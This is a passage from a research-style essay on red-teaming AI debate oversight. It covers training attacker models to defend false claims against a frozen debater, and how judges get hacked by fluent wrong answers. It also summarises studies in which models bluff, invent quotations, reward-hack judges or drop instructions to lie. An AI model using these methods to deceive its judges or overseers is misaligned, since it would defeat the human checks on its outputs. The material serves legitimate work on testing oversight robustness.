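The critic in these runs was learning alongside the proposer, and the protection may depend on that. In the paper's preliminary experiments, runs with frozen critics did no better than the lone proposer and sometimes worse, and the team concludes that training the two together is essential. The paper gives few details, and those critics appear to have been existing models accessed through an API, not models trained to debate. Still, a best-response attack also keeps the critic from adapting while the proposer learns, so the lie rate could climb towards the no-opponent rate as the attack goes on, even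 if the critic held up well against its training partner.

The team also weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than fifty words, so that it probably could no longer solve the problems alone. Without a critic, the proposer hacked this judge faster than the standard one. Adding a critic helped keep the judge's verdicts accurate and raised the proposer's accuracy, and adding a rebuttal from the proposer improved both further. With the rebuttal, accuracy came close to what the standard judge achieved with a critic alone. Preliminary runs with the standard judge had found no benefit from a rebuttal.

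A debater's apparent strength depends on the judge. In the weakened runs without a rebuttal, the critic mostly bluffed, including by inventing quotations, and easily swayed the judge. An attacker in the critic's role would score highly against almost any proposer.

### When the judge makes a good critic look bad

Elasky and colleagues offer a way to predict when a critic can protect a judge. In their five pairings of debater and judge, the critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated its statements as claims to check rather than testimony to summarize. Both conditions held in the three pairings where debate helped. Both failed in the other two, where the judges' rate of checking fell by tens of percentage points after a critic had spoken. With only five pairings, they present this as a hypothesis, and they cannot fully rule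 out general differences in ability as the explanation.

A tester can measure both conditions before the attack. If the frozen critic classifies answers no better than the judge, it is unsurprising that it protects the judge only a little. If it classifies them much better and the judge still believes the lies, the tester should look at how the critic explains the flaws and whether the judge checks them. Persuading the judge may be harder than recognizing wrong answers. In the Google DeepMind experiments, a critic trained with ground-truth labels learned to recognize wrong answers well but made slow progress at convincing the judge of the truth.

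A credulous judge can have the opposite effect and make an ordinary critic look impressive. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes an AI judge from earlier work that accepted a lone model's answer about 90% of the time, regardless of which answer the model was defending, so almost any objection would improve on that. He and his collaborators later trained a better-calibrated judge, and debate kept its advantage over a lone model, which suggests that the judge's credulity did not fully explain the earlier result.

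### Unseen judges can share the same blind spot

An unseen judge is a useful control only insofar as its errors differ from the training judge's. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested this with grade-school maths problems and a small Qwen model that judged its own answers. Zhou limited the model's written reasoning to keep its accuracy low. Over two rounds of training against the judge, the share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed near 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, acceptance hardly changed and accuracy rose by about three percentage points, so the inflated acceptance came from optimizing against the judge.

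The wrong answers also fooled judges not used in training. A larger Qwen model's acceptance rate for them rose from 57% to 77%, and a Gemma model's from 76% to 92%. A Llama model's rate rose less, from 48% to 57%, but the gap between its acceptance rates for right and wrong answers fell from 27 points to 8. Requiring a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma judge all to agree still let through 55% of the wrong answers in the most favourable of three runs.

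Training against all three judges at once raised the share of wrong answers accepted by the larger Qwen model, which was not one of the three, from 56% to 85%. That model belongs to the same family as the policy and one of the training judges, so this is a weak test of how the errors carry over to a very different judge. Zhou also studied judges without debate, and a critic might have pointed out the arithmetic errors.

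Zhou shows that this kind of inflation can raise the judge's acceptance rate above the true accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers. A model that is right 90% of the time can therefore gain at most 10 percentage points by hacking its judge. The limit doesn't constrain an attacker that always defends falsehoods, because all of its answers are wrong.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found similar inflation in a more varied set of judges. He trained two small Qwen models on the same kind of maths problem, in twelve pairings of model and judge. The judges' acceptance of held-out answers rose in all eleven pairings where he recorded it, but average accuracy never rose by more than four percentage points. When the rewards came from the answer key instead of a judge, the larger model improved by 5.4 points. The smaller model made no detectable improvement even then,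 so it is unclear whether the judges limited its accuracy.

The errors were often ordinary ones in fluent solutions. In one example, the strongest judge accepted a solution in which the model correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then added these up to 31 instead of 41.

A judge's size did not reliably predict how easily it could be hacked. Three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each from a different family, ended up accepting 47%, 76% and 89% of the smaller model's wrong answers. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start tended to be harder to hack, although twelve pairings are too few to rule out other explanations. A tester should therefore choose an unseen judge by measuring its errors on ordinary answers rather than relying on its size.

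Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges and formed every panel of three from its five best. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, because the top judges shared most of their errors. One judge that makes different errors is probably more useful to a tester than several similar ones.

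### What human judges add

If debate will eventually help people supervise AI systems, the most relevant unseen judge is a person. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* gives some reason to think people and models respond differently to debate. Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about unfamiliar technologies. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. Their accuracy did not improve when they heard from only one side.

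Results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. The human and model figures are hard to compare because the researchers arranged for about half of the people to start with a mistaken belief about the topic, and the models started with much higher accuracy. Weighting votes across several judges raised human accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no way of combining model judges improved accuracy significantly.

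People have exploitable habits too. Liu and colleagues tested rhetorical devices that target four of them: giving too much weight to early information, overlooking fallacies, respecting jargon and preferring length. The estimated shifts in verdicts ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 percentage points, but only the pooled effect was statistically significant.

The way the study selected its debates matters for the unseen-judge control. It tested each manipulated debate on six language models and kept it only if at least one shifted towards the manipulated side and none shifted away. The arguments that passed this screening also shifted people towards the manipulated side. The study had no unscreened group for comparison, so it doesn't show that the screening made the arguments more persuasive to people. It does show that lies found with a model judge may work on humans, so the tester has to check whether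 they do.

Training an attacker directly on human verdicts would be expensive. Wang's small runs used 64 verdicts per step for at least 150 steps, or at least 9,600 in total. Liu and colleagues paid each participant $4.50 for one debate. At that rate, 9,600 human verdicts would cost about $43,000, and the attacker would still be far smaller than any model worth testing. A tester can more realistically ask people to judge a random sample of finished debates. The sample should include debates in which the model judge ruled against the attacker, since the attacker's arguments may still fool people in some of them.

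### Judges that know the answer, and judges that keep learning

A judge that follows the answer key can't be fooled, so it can't reward an attacker for lying. The key is still useful after the debates, because someone who has it can reread the ones the frozen debater lost and mark whether the debater named the real flaw. If it never did, the tester may have found a missing refutation. If it named the flaw clearly and still lost, the judge is more likely to be at fault.

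A judge can also work out its own answer. When Zhou asked a judge to commit to an answer before using the one it was shown, it accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was just told to recompute the solution. This worked because the judge could solve almost all of these problems. In a similar test on programming problems, committing first made a weaker judge slightly worse. Debate is meant for questions the judge can't answer alone, so a judge that commits first is a good control on easier questions but a poor substitute for the judge under test.

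The remaining option is to let the judge learn during the attack. Developers who find an attacker hacking their judge would presumably try to correct the judge, and the tester may want to know which lies would still fool it. Radhakrishnan trained a judge on correct answers while the debaters were also learning. Its accuracy on new questions about stories it could not see rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. The blind judge received the same training and did not improve, which suggests that the first judge had become better at using the arguments.

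That experiment trained both sides and did not attack a frozen debater. If the judge changes during an attack, the attacker no longer has a fixed game to best-respond to, and a fall in the attacker's lie rate may reflect the judge's progress rather than the debater's strength. The attacker may also corrupt what the judge learns. *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that judges trained on an adversarial debater's transcripts can keep their performance on the monitored task while becoming less reliable on related questions.

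Retraining the judge between attacks is cleaner than retraining it during them. The tester finishes one attack, trains the judge on the correct verdicts, freezes it again and starts a new attack from scratch, so each round has its own fixed judge and its own no-opponent control. If the lie rate with no opponent falls from round to round but the rate against the frozen debater does not, the lies that still succeed are a good place to look for refutations the debater never learned.

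## What model should the attacker start from?

The main attack should start from a copy of the frozen debater. If the copy learns to win, superior ability can't explain the result, because both sides began with the same weights. But a copy may miss the same things as the frozen debater, and if its earlier training encouraged honesty, it will be bad at defending false claims at first. A tester should therefore also attack with a copy that has been trained to defend false claims, and with a model that has had no debate training. A stronger model is worth adding mainly because its failure to win would be informative.

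### Five starting points compared

| Starting model | What it knows about the frozen debater | Strategies it can reach | What its failure would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the frozen debater | Almost everything at the start | Mostly variations on what self-play taught | Little, if the two share a blind spot |
| Earlier checkpoint | The debater's older habits | Some that later training dropped | Little, if it is much weaker |
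| Model before debate training | Only what the two had in common before debate training | A wide range, none of it adapted to the judge | Perhaps only that it won too rarely to learn |
| Model fine-tuned on dishonest debates | Depends on which model the tester fine-tunes | Lies that resemble its examples | Those kinds of lie fail, or the examples were poor |
| Stronger model | Little at the start | Perhaps some that the debater could never find | The most, provided that it really tried to lie |

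An attacker that starts as a copy of the frozen debater can predict it perfectly at first, but the predictions get worse as training changes the attacker. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in their attack on KataGo. When their adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network, not its own, to predict KataGo's replies. A debate attacker could likewise sample the frozen debater's reply to a draft statement before committing to the statement, whatever model the attacker started from. The ability to predict the opponent is therefore a weak reason to start from a copy, and equal skill is a much better one.

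Shared blind spots affect the two seats differently. Suppose neither model can detect that a certain algebraic shortcut is invalid. An attacking proposer may use the shortcut by mistake, and the frozen critic won't catch it. Training then rewards the shortcut, even though the error wasn't deliberate. To lie on purpose, the same proposer has to plant an error it recognises, which the frozen critic will probably recognise too. An attacking critic is worse off, because it can't point out the bad shortcut in the frozen proposer's work. Further training may be slow to help, since Brown, Kirch and colleagues found in 2026 that a critic with a built-in blind spot recovers slowly, and more slowly under weak judges.

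The opposite approach is to start from a model that has learned as little as possible from the victim's training. Wang and colleagues gave their Go adversary random weights, partly because they thought this would encourage it to look for weaknesses instead of becoming a stronger player. A language model with random weights produces gibberish, so the closest equivalent in debate is the model before debate training. This model starts without the habits of self-play, but it still has to learn what persuades the judge.

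Such an attacker may lose every debate at first and have nothing to learn from, which is probably what happened to Timbers and colleagues' chess attacker. Wang and colleagues dealt with this by training their adversary against early checkpoints of KataGo, then later ones. A debate tester who has kept the frozen debater's earlier checkpoints can do the same, as long as the last stage of training and all the reported debates use the frozen debater itself.

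An earlier checkpoint is a middle option between a copy of the frozen debater and the model before debate training. It may still use lies that the frozen debater has forgotten how to refute, but the tester may have to go back a long way to find a checkpoint that behaves differently from the frozen debater. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, matches between neighbouring checkpoints showed that the critic stopped improving consistently after about 25% of training and the proposer after about 40%. Later checkpoints may still have differed in strategy, since two debaters can win equally often with different arguments. Very early checkpoints also have a drawback, because the critic often conceded early in training and rarely did so later.

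### Why models trained to be honest lie badly at first

When some language models have to defend a wrong answer, they admit that it is wrong or hint at this clearly enough for the judge to notice. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* calls this behaviour self-defeating and attributes it to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly and so tends to promote honesty.

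Debaters arguing for a wrong answer seldom gave themselves away on reading-comprehension questions about long stories. A long story usually contains sentences that seem to support the wrong answer, and the researchers had assigned the wrong answer that human readers found most tempting. On other questions, including the MMLU exam questions, the debaters often couldn't build a persuasive argument for the wrong answer and conceded, or pointed out errors they had planted themselves. Changes to the prompt didn't fix this. An attacker could therefore look weak on maths and capable on stories even if the frozen debater defended both equally well.

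If the attacker always concedes when it is wrong, the judge is right every time and the frozen debater appears unbeatable, but the test has measured only the attacker's reluctance to lie. Telling the attacker more plainly to deceive may not help, as the same paper warns that RLHF-trained models are more likely to concede when the prompt says that their answer is wrong or tells them to be deceptive. Rewording a small part of the prompt for a model arguing alone also led it to concede on an additional 3% of the questions.

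They expected "helpful-only" models, which developers train to follow instructions but not to be honest or harmless, to debate better on such questions. They did not test this. The models they used, such as GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1, are now old, though a much newer model showed a similar weakness in 2026.

A model that argues poorly for wrong answers may improve quickly once it is optimized to win. The researchers used best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes several arguments and a second model picks the most persuasive. When a model argued alone, this helped it more with wrong answers than with right ones. The researchers attribute this to RLHF, which had already made the models good at defending right answers and so left more room to improve on wrong ones. In debates, the 16 candidate arguments for a wrong answer also varied more in persuasiveness than those for the right answer,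 so the model's typical argument for a wrong answer was much weaker than its best.

When an opponent was present, however, the same kind of optimisation helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one. That result supports the debate hypothesis, but it comes from a tournament in which all the debaters faced various opponents. No debater trained against one fixed opponent until it found a weakness, so the tournament doesn't show how well a dedicated attacker could do.

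### Arguing against one's own beliefs

A debater that argues for a false answer may also believe it, and most debate experiments don't check. In a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, Carro and colleagues measured the debaters' beliefs before the debates. They asked four models 300 questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model answered every question five times, and its most common answer counted as its belief. The researchers dropped every question where paraphrasing changed any model's answer, which left 145.

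Every pair of models then debated each question before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words. In one version, both debaters wrote at the same time and each argued both sides, so neither always had the easier position. All four models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed.

Ratings of the arguments themselves gave the opposite result. Carro and colleagues showed GPT-5-chat pairs of arguments. Each pair was written by one model about one question, with one argument in line with that model's belief and one against it. GPT-5-chat tended to prefer the argument against the belief. For all four models, it found these arguments clearer and more relevant. It also judged that they cited more evidence and attacked the opponent more.

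The researchers suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, as it seems to in people, but they are unsure whether this applies to language models. The difference may also be due to the method, since one model judged whole debates and a different model compared single arguments from those debates.

The advantage of arguing from belief is also uncertain. When both sides wrote at once, the judge chose the same position on a given question in 84.5% of its verdicts, whoever was arguing for it. If the debaters mostly agreed with the judge, some of their apparent persuasiveness came from defending positions the judge already favored. Carro and colleagues also concede that their measure of belief is fairly weak. Since the questions had no right answers, the study can't show whether false claims are harder to defend.

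A tester shouldn't assume that a model that writes polished arguments will be a good attacker. A copy of the frozen debater may write clearer, better-supported arguments for answers it would itself mark wrong and still lose more often. The tester should therefore compare starting models by how often they win the judge's verdict.

### An instruction to lie may not last

The simplest way to get a dishonest attacker is to tell a model to mislead the judge and then train it to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), the team told the proposer to give a convincing solution with a wrong final answer, and trained it with and without an ordinary critic. They repeated both versions with the weakened judge, which could not reason before giving its verdict, and added a third in which the critic was also told to mislead the judge, by getting it to reject right answers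 and accept wrong ones.

The proposer began with far lower accuracy than usual, and not all of its lies were subtle. It made unexplained leaps, gave answers that its own working didn't support, and sometimes revealed its instructions outright, with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". The misled critic was vague and pedantic, often missed obvious errors, and sometimes conceded to flawed maths. (Conceding was arguably what its instructions required when the proposer was wrong.)

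Training then brought the proposer's accuracy back to about the same peak as in runs with ordinary prompts. Late in training, the proposer ignored the instruction to lie and solved the problems. According to the team, this happened because solving a problem correctly was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. In the runs without a critic, the proposer learned to disregard the prompt over roughly the first 20% of training.

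Under the weakened judge, the misled critic kept inventing arithmetic errors and other flaws, and the judge kept believing it. The verdicts were less accurate than in debates with ordinary prompts, but the proposer's accuracy still improved.

The reward seems to explain both outcomes better than the prompts do. The proposer earned more when it abandoned its instructions and gave answers that the judge could confirm. The critic earned more whenever the judge rejected a solution, so it had reason to keep inventing flaws in right answers but not to follow the other half of its instructions and defend wrong ones. Critics with ordinary prompts also learned to bluff this judge, though the misleading prompt probably made the bluffing somewhat worse.

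A tester who starts with a model prompted to lie and rewards it only for winning may therefore end up with an honest debater. If that attacker is telling no successful lies at the end of training, the frozen debater may not have faced a serious liar since early in the run. The tester should track how often the attacker defends false claims throughout training, and will probably need to reward successful lies, not just wins.

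The evidence comes from a proposer and critic that learned together and shared weights, so a proposer facing a frozen opponent might behave differently. However, the proposer also stopped following its instructions when no critic was present, which suggests that the judge's reward was the cause. The team calls prompted misalignment a relatively mild stress test and leaves misalignment learned during training for future work.

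### Giving the attacker practice at lying

Fine-tuning on dishonest debates can give the attacker a better start than a prompt. It teaches the model to hold a false position through several turns without giving itself away. In a parallel case from research on AI agents, *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) reports that an untrained attacker couldn't reliably produce valid adversarial tasks, so the researchers fine-tuned it on examples from another model before starting adversarial training.

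Training or prompting a model with example debates doesn't guarantee much improvement. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on debates between people. The model became more persuasive but still ranked below Claude 2.0, which the researchers partly blamed on GPT-3.5-Turbo's short context window, because it forced them to cut the stories. Placing example debates in Claude 2.1's prompt helped even less. Eight examples raised its rating slightly, 32 lowered it, and picking the best of eight arguments worked much better than either.

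The choice of examples also limits what the attacker tries. If every example hides a sign error, the attacker will probably hide sign errors, and its failure would show little about the frozen debater's defence against a misleading quotation. Mixing several kinds of lie should help. Keeping some debates in which the attacker defends the truth should also help, by preserving its ability to argue well. The tester can fine-tune a copy of the frozen debater on these examples, which keeps the two sides roughly equal in ability.

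### What a stronger attacker can show

A stronger model can win without finding any particular flaw in its opponent. In Carro and colleagues' debates, o3 won more than 70% of the time with no debate training. Its Elo rating, a score that predicts win rates from differences in skill, was about 98 points above Claude Sonnet 4's. On the usual Elo scale, that gap predicts that o3 would win about 64% of debates against Sonnet 4. A tester who froze Sonnet 4 and attacked it with o3 could expect o3 to win about that often before any training.

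A win by an attacker built on a stronger model than the debater still counts towards exploitability in the formal sense, but it is weaker evidence about whether the debater's training stopped too early. The debater may have done as well as any model of its size could, and debate relies on the assumption that the two sides have similar ability.

To help determine whether the stronger model won because of its extra ability, the tester can fine-tune a copy of the frozen debater on the stronger model's successful lies. If the copy then wins with them on new questions, a model of that size could learn the strategy, and self-play failed to find it. If the copy can't use them, the strategy may require the stronger model's extra ability, or the fine-tuning may have been inadequate.

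A stronger model's failure is more informative, because lack of skill is an unlikely explanation if the model has practiced lying, trained hard against the frozen debater and still gained nothing. It could still have missed a weakness that a weaker attacker would find. The Go adversary found such a weakness despite playing worse than human amateurs.

### Checking the attackers before the attack

Before training an attacker to lie, the tester should have it defend true claims in its assigned role, against the same frozen debater and in front of the same judge. An attacking critic would do this by pointing out real flaws in wrong solutions. The tester will probably have to supply some of the wrong solutions, since a good proposer makes few mistakes. The invented figures below show why this check matters.

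| Debater | Wins when defending true claims | Wins when defending false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play proposer | 62% | 9% |
| Attacker A | 60% | 10% |
| Attacker B | 15% | 9% |

Attackers A and B do about equally badly with false claims. B can't win even when its claim is true, so its losses show almost nothing about the frozen debater. A argues about as well as the ordinary proposer, so either its false claims are hard to defend or it isn't arguing for them as well as it can. The tester should read a sample of A's losing debates and count how often it admits or hints that its claim is false. If A concedes in half of them, it needs practice at lying before the attack begins.

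The tester should also measure how accurately the attacker classifies answers on its own. Helpful critics in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues could tell right answers from wrong ones. An attacking critic without this skill will sometimes endorse the truth or attack a real error by accident, making its results hard to interpret. The tester should repeat the check after the attack to see whether training has damaged the skill.

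The tester should also run the attack from several starting models, with several random seeds for each. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) gives some indirect support for this. In a simulated physical contest from the paper, an attacker won 87% of games against its victim, but only about 10% after the victim had trained against it. New attackers trained against the hardened victim won at least as often as the first one originally had. The first attacker made the victim fall without touching it, while the new ones lay on the ground and tripped it. This shows that a victim can resist one attacker and still be vulnerable to others. It doesn't show that different seeds alone would find different weaknesses, because the victim had changed before the new attackers were trained.

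With a small budget, a reasonable minimum is to start from both a copy of the frozen debater that has practised lying and the model from before debate training. Three seeds of each would give six attacks. The tester should report all six results, because one success is enough to show a weakness, and the number of failures shows how easily a smaller test would have missed it.

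## What should the attacker be rewarded for?

To measure how often the judge accepts false claims, a tester should reward the attacker with the judge's score only when the attacker argues for something false, since an attacker rewarded for every win may learn to argue honestly. A second attacker rewarded for every win is still worth training, because exploitability includes honest wins.

### The candidate rewards

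The judge's score, s, is the share of the judge's verdicts in a debate that favour the attacker. F is 1 if the attacker argued for a false verdict and 0 if it argued for a true one. So F = 1 when an attacking proposer's answer is wrong, or when the answer an attacking critic argued against is right.

| Reward | Formula | What the ideal attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score alone | R = s | Argues for whichever verdict wins more often, true or false |
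| Judge's score for false verdicts only | R = F × s | Lies wherever some lie can win |
| Judge's score with a false side assigned | R = s, with F fixed at 1 | Makes the best case for its assigned falsehood |
| Any of these with penalties | R − penalties | Gives up some wins to stay short, well formatted or close to its starting model |

The best response a\* maximizes the first reward. The second reward has a different optimum, the attacker with the highest rate of successful lies. Where no lie can win, the second reward is zero for both lying and arguing the truth, so it gives the attacker no incentive to keep trying to lie. A negative reward for arguing the truth fixes this.

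Under the third reward, the attacker might abandon its assigned side, as proposers prompted to lie did in Google DeepMind's runs. The tester should therefore reward the attacker only when the verdict favours the assigned falsehood, whatever the attacker argued.

### An attacker that learns to tell the truth

Suppose an attacker wins 70% of its debates when it defends the truth and 20% when it lies. (These figures are invented.)

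| Reward | Average reward for truth | Average reward for lying | Successful lies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score alone | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0% |
| Judge's score for false verdicts only | 0 | 0.20 | 20% |
| Judge's score with a false side assigned | Not available | 0.20 | 20% |

An attacker rewarded only with the judge's score learns to be honest, so the test records no successful lies, even though one lie in five would have succeeded. Training the attacker with either of the other rewards reveals this 20% success rate.

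Lying could win more often than telling the truth on some questions even if it wins less often on average. Suppose the truth wins 70% of the time on every question, while lies win 90% on ten questions in a hundred and about 12% on the rest. Lies still win 20% on average. But an ideal attacker rewarded only for winning would lie on those ten questions, winning 72% of its debates overall and telling 9 successful lies per hundred. If such an attacker never lies, lying didn't win more often than telling the truth on any of the questions.

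That is roughly what proponents of debate hope for. They need honesty to be the better strategy, even if some lies succeed. On this view, it is good news if an attacker rewarded only for winning never lies, and the 20% applies to an attacker that debate training would never produce.

The 20% figure is still useful for two reasons. A model might lie for reasons unrelated to the debate reward, such as to sabotage research, and developers would then need to know how often a determined liar succeeds. The attacker may also have settled on honesty because it was easier to learn, before finding lies that would have won more, and a record of no lies would not show whether this had happened.

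### Rewarding a model for being wrong

Earlier work on prover-verifier games, where one model writes solutions and a weaker one checks them, has rewarded models for being deliberately wrong. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained small verifiers to predict whether solutions to grade-school maths problems were correct. They prompted a larger prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky", and rewarded the sneaky prover for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. No opponent argued back, so the work is more useful for its reward designs than as an example of attacking a debater.

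Their theory sets two conditions on the reward. Every solution that fits the prover's role must get a higher reward than every solution that doesn't, and among those that fit, more convincing ones must get higher rewards. F × s breaks the first condition when a lie scores zero, because the lie then gets no more reward than the truth.

They tried three rewards. Below, V is the verifier's score for a solution, and "average" is the mean V of the prover's solutions to the same problem in the same role.

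| Reward | What a sneaky prover earns |
|---|---|
| Verifier score alone | V, whether the solution is right or wrong |
| Correctness-gated | V if the solution is wrong, −2 if it is right |
| Signed relative | If V is above average, the excess for a wrong solution and minus the excess for a right one; otherwise −1 |

The signed reward can penalize an unconvincing wrong solution more than a right one. A right solution that scores 0.4 above average loses 0.4, while a wrong solution that scores below average loses 1. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately put convincingness ahead of wrongness because it helped training converge. The sneaky prover eventually wrote wrong solutions that scored as high as the helpful prover's right ones.

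With the gated reward, the sneaky prover's answers quickly became wrong but took longer to become convincing, and the verifier didn't become steadily harder to fool over successive training rounds. The researchers suspect that the two roles developed different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without checking the maths. They may also have tuned this reward less well. A difference in style is a problem when training a verifier, but much less of one when attacking a judge that doesn't learn. The researchers used the gated reward to test finished verifiers and considered it a strong attack.

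Rewarding provers only for the verifier's score also led them to write wrong solutions, and accuracy fell below 20% when the verifier was exploitable. Rewarding an attacker only for winning can therefore uncover lies when the judge is weak and nobody objects. It is most likely to miss lies when the debater and judge are good enough that honesty earns more reward than lying, but not good enough to stop every lie.

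Later work trains the liar differently or does without one. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the sneaky model the correct answer so it can avoid that answer without solving the problem. The model loses 2 points for giving the correct answer or a wrong solution that scores below average. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) replaces the trained liar with evidence altered by random noise. This avoids training an adversary, but random noise doesn't search for an opponent's weaknesses, so it would be a poor substitute in a best-response test.

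### What penalties change

The penalty for exceeding the word limit is part of the game, and so is a second penalty in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which replaces the whole reward with −1 if a debater doesn't produce its private reasoning in the required format. If each excess word lowers the reward by 0.002, an ideal attacker will still write fifty of them whenever they raise its chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points.

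A penalty for moving away from the starting model is the tester's own choice. It usually takes the form

R(y) − β log(a(y) / a₀(y))

where a(y) is the probability that the attacker writes statement y, a₀(y) is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the attacker's statements, the log term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. For an attacker that makes a single statement, the optimum is

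a\*(y) = a₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ideal attacker therefore still favours statements that the starting model was likely to make, and raises the probability of those that earn more.

Suppose that only one false proof ever wins, that it always wins, and that the starting model writes it once in a million attempts. The optimal attacker then writes it about 2% of the time with β = 0.1 and more than 99% of the time with β = 0.05. A strong penalty can therefore hide a weakness that a perfect search would have found, and it most suppresses the strategies that self-play rarely produced.

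The penalty does help keep the attacker's text readable, which matters because a judge may respond to gibberish in ways that have little to do with the debater. Kim and Lee use β = 0.001, which rules out very little. A penalty this small is sensible, and the tester should leave it out of the attacker's final win rate.

### Should the reward use the answer key?

Multiplying by F requires ground truth, which is missing where debate would be most useful. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* does not use ground-truth labels in its debate rewards, because developers who had labels could simply reward correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues list the need for labels as a limitation of their method. A debater that withstands an attack on solved maths problems might still fail on open research questions or value judgments, where a judge has more trouble telling a sound argument from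 a merely persuasive one.

On the other hand, the attacker is trained to test the debater, not to be deployed. The tester can use the answer key to train a good attacker, then have it debate without seeing the key. Any lie it wins with was also available to an opponent that never had labels, so the lower bound on exploitability still holds. The tester also needs the key to count successful lies, whatever the reward.

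Assigning the attacker a false side also requires labels, because someone has to know which side is false. The debaters in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* argued for the wrong answer half the time, which was possible only because the questions had known answers. The judge's score, used by itself, is the only basic reward that needs no labels during training.

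For a test on solved questions, the case for using labels seems stronger. The main drawback is that the result covers only such questions, and errors in the answer key would reward the attacker for defending the truth. Showing the attacker the answer, as Kim and Lee did, goes further because it gives the attacker information that the frozen debater lacks. A tester who does this should report those results separately.

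### Knowing the truth and convincing the judge

Even with perfect labels, an attacker may struggle to learn. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports two experiments in which a frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the solutions and only the critic learned. In one, the critic earned reward when its own assessment of each solution matched the answer key, and it learned to do this well. In the other, it earned reward when the frozen judge reached the correct verdict, so it had to defend right solutions as well as expose wrong ones, and its reward rose only slowly.

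The model could evidently learn to recognise wrong answers, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the slow progress. The team suggests that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have changed its initial assessment too rarely. They tested neither explanation and didn't study the transcripts in detail. They also warn against comparing the rewards from the two experiments directly, because the critic's task differed between them.

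A tester can check for both problems before starting an attack. A judge is noisy if it gives different verdicts on repeated readings of the same debate, and stubborn if its verdicts are consistent but rarely change after the attacker speaks. Collecting more verdicts helps with noise but not with stubbornness.

The second experiment resembles a best-response attack because one debater and the judge are frozen while the other debater learns. But the critic's goal was to help the judge reach the correct verdict. An attacker rewarded for false verdicts would face the same judge but might learn faster, because it could exploit any blind spot. The team also thinks it is harder to convince a judge of the truth about a flawed solution than to point out mistakes or exploit blind spots.

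### Learning from rare wins

Rewarding successful lies doesn't help if the attacker almost never produces one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives an idea of how often lies succeed without training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended wrong answers to difficult science questions before a weaker verifier, Claude Haiku 4.5, and fooled it in 6.1% of 198 runs. When the prompt also said that the verifier was a smaller model and asked for a convincing defence, the rate was 9.1%. The paper notes that these figures cover only two strategies and put no limit on what an adaptive liar could achieve.

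Success rates this low cause trouble for a common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at each question, and the method compares them with one another. Each attempt's advantage determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every attempt loses, every reward equals the group average, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes no gradient. At a success rate of 12 in 198 (the 6.1% above), this would happen in about 61% of groups of eight, since (186/198)⁸ ≈ 0.61, if all questions were equally hard. The real share would probably be higher, because wins tend to cluster on certain questions. With groups of 32, the calculation gives about 14%.

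He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, found that between 28% and 45% of training batches on maths problems gave no useful signal because the rewards were identical, which happens when every attempt in a group succeeds as well as when every attempt fails. Across 245 training configurations, the share of such batches early in training explained 62% of the variance in final accuracy. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every attempt failed and a model's relative performance. Neither correlation shows that the missing signal caused all of the difference in performance, since harder problems would also produce both correlations.

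When a group of eight has only one winner, that winner gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each loser gets about −0.4. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) highlights the disproportionate weight given to such rare wins. If a noisy judge accepted a hopeless lie by chance, training would strongly encourage that lie. These accidents should largely cancel out over many groups, but they slow the attacker's learning.

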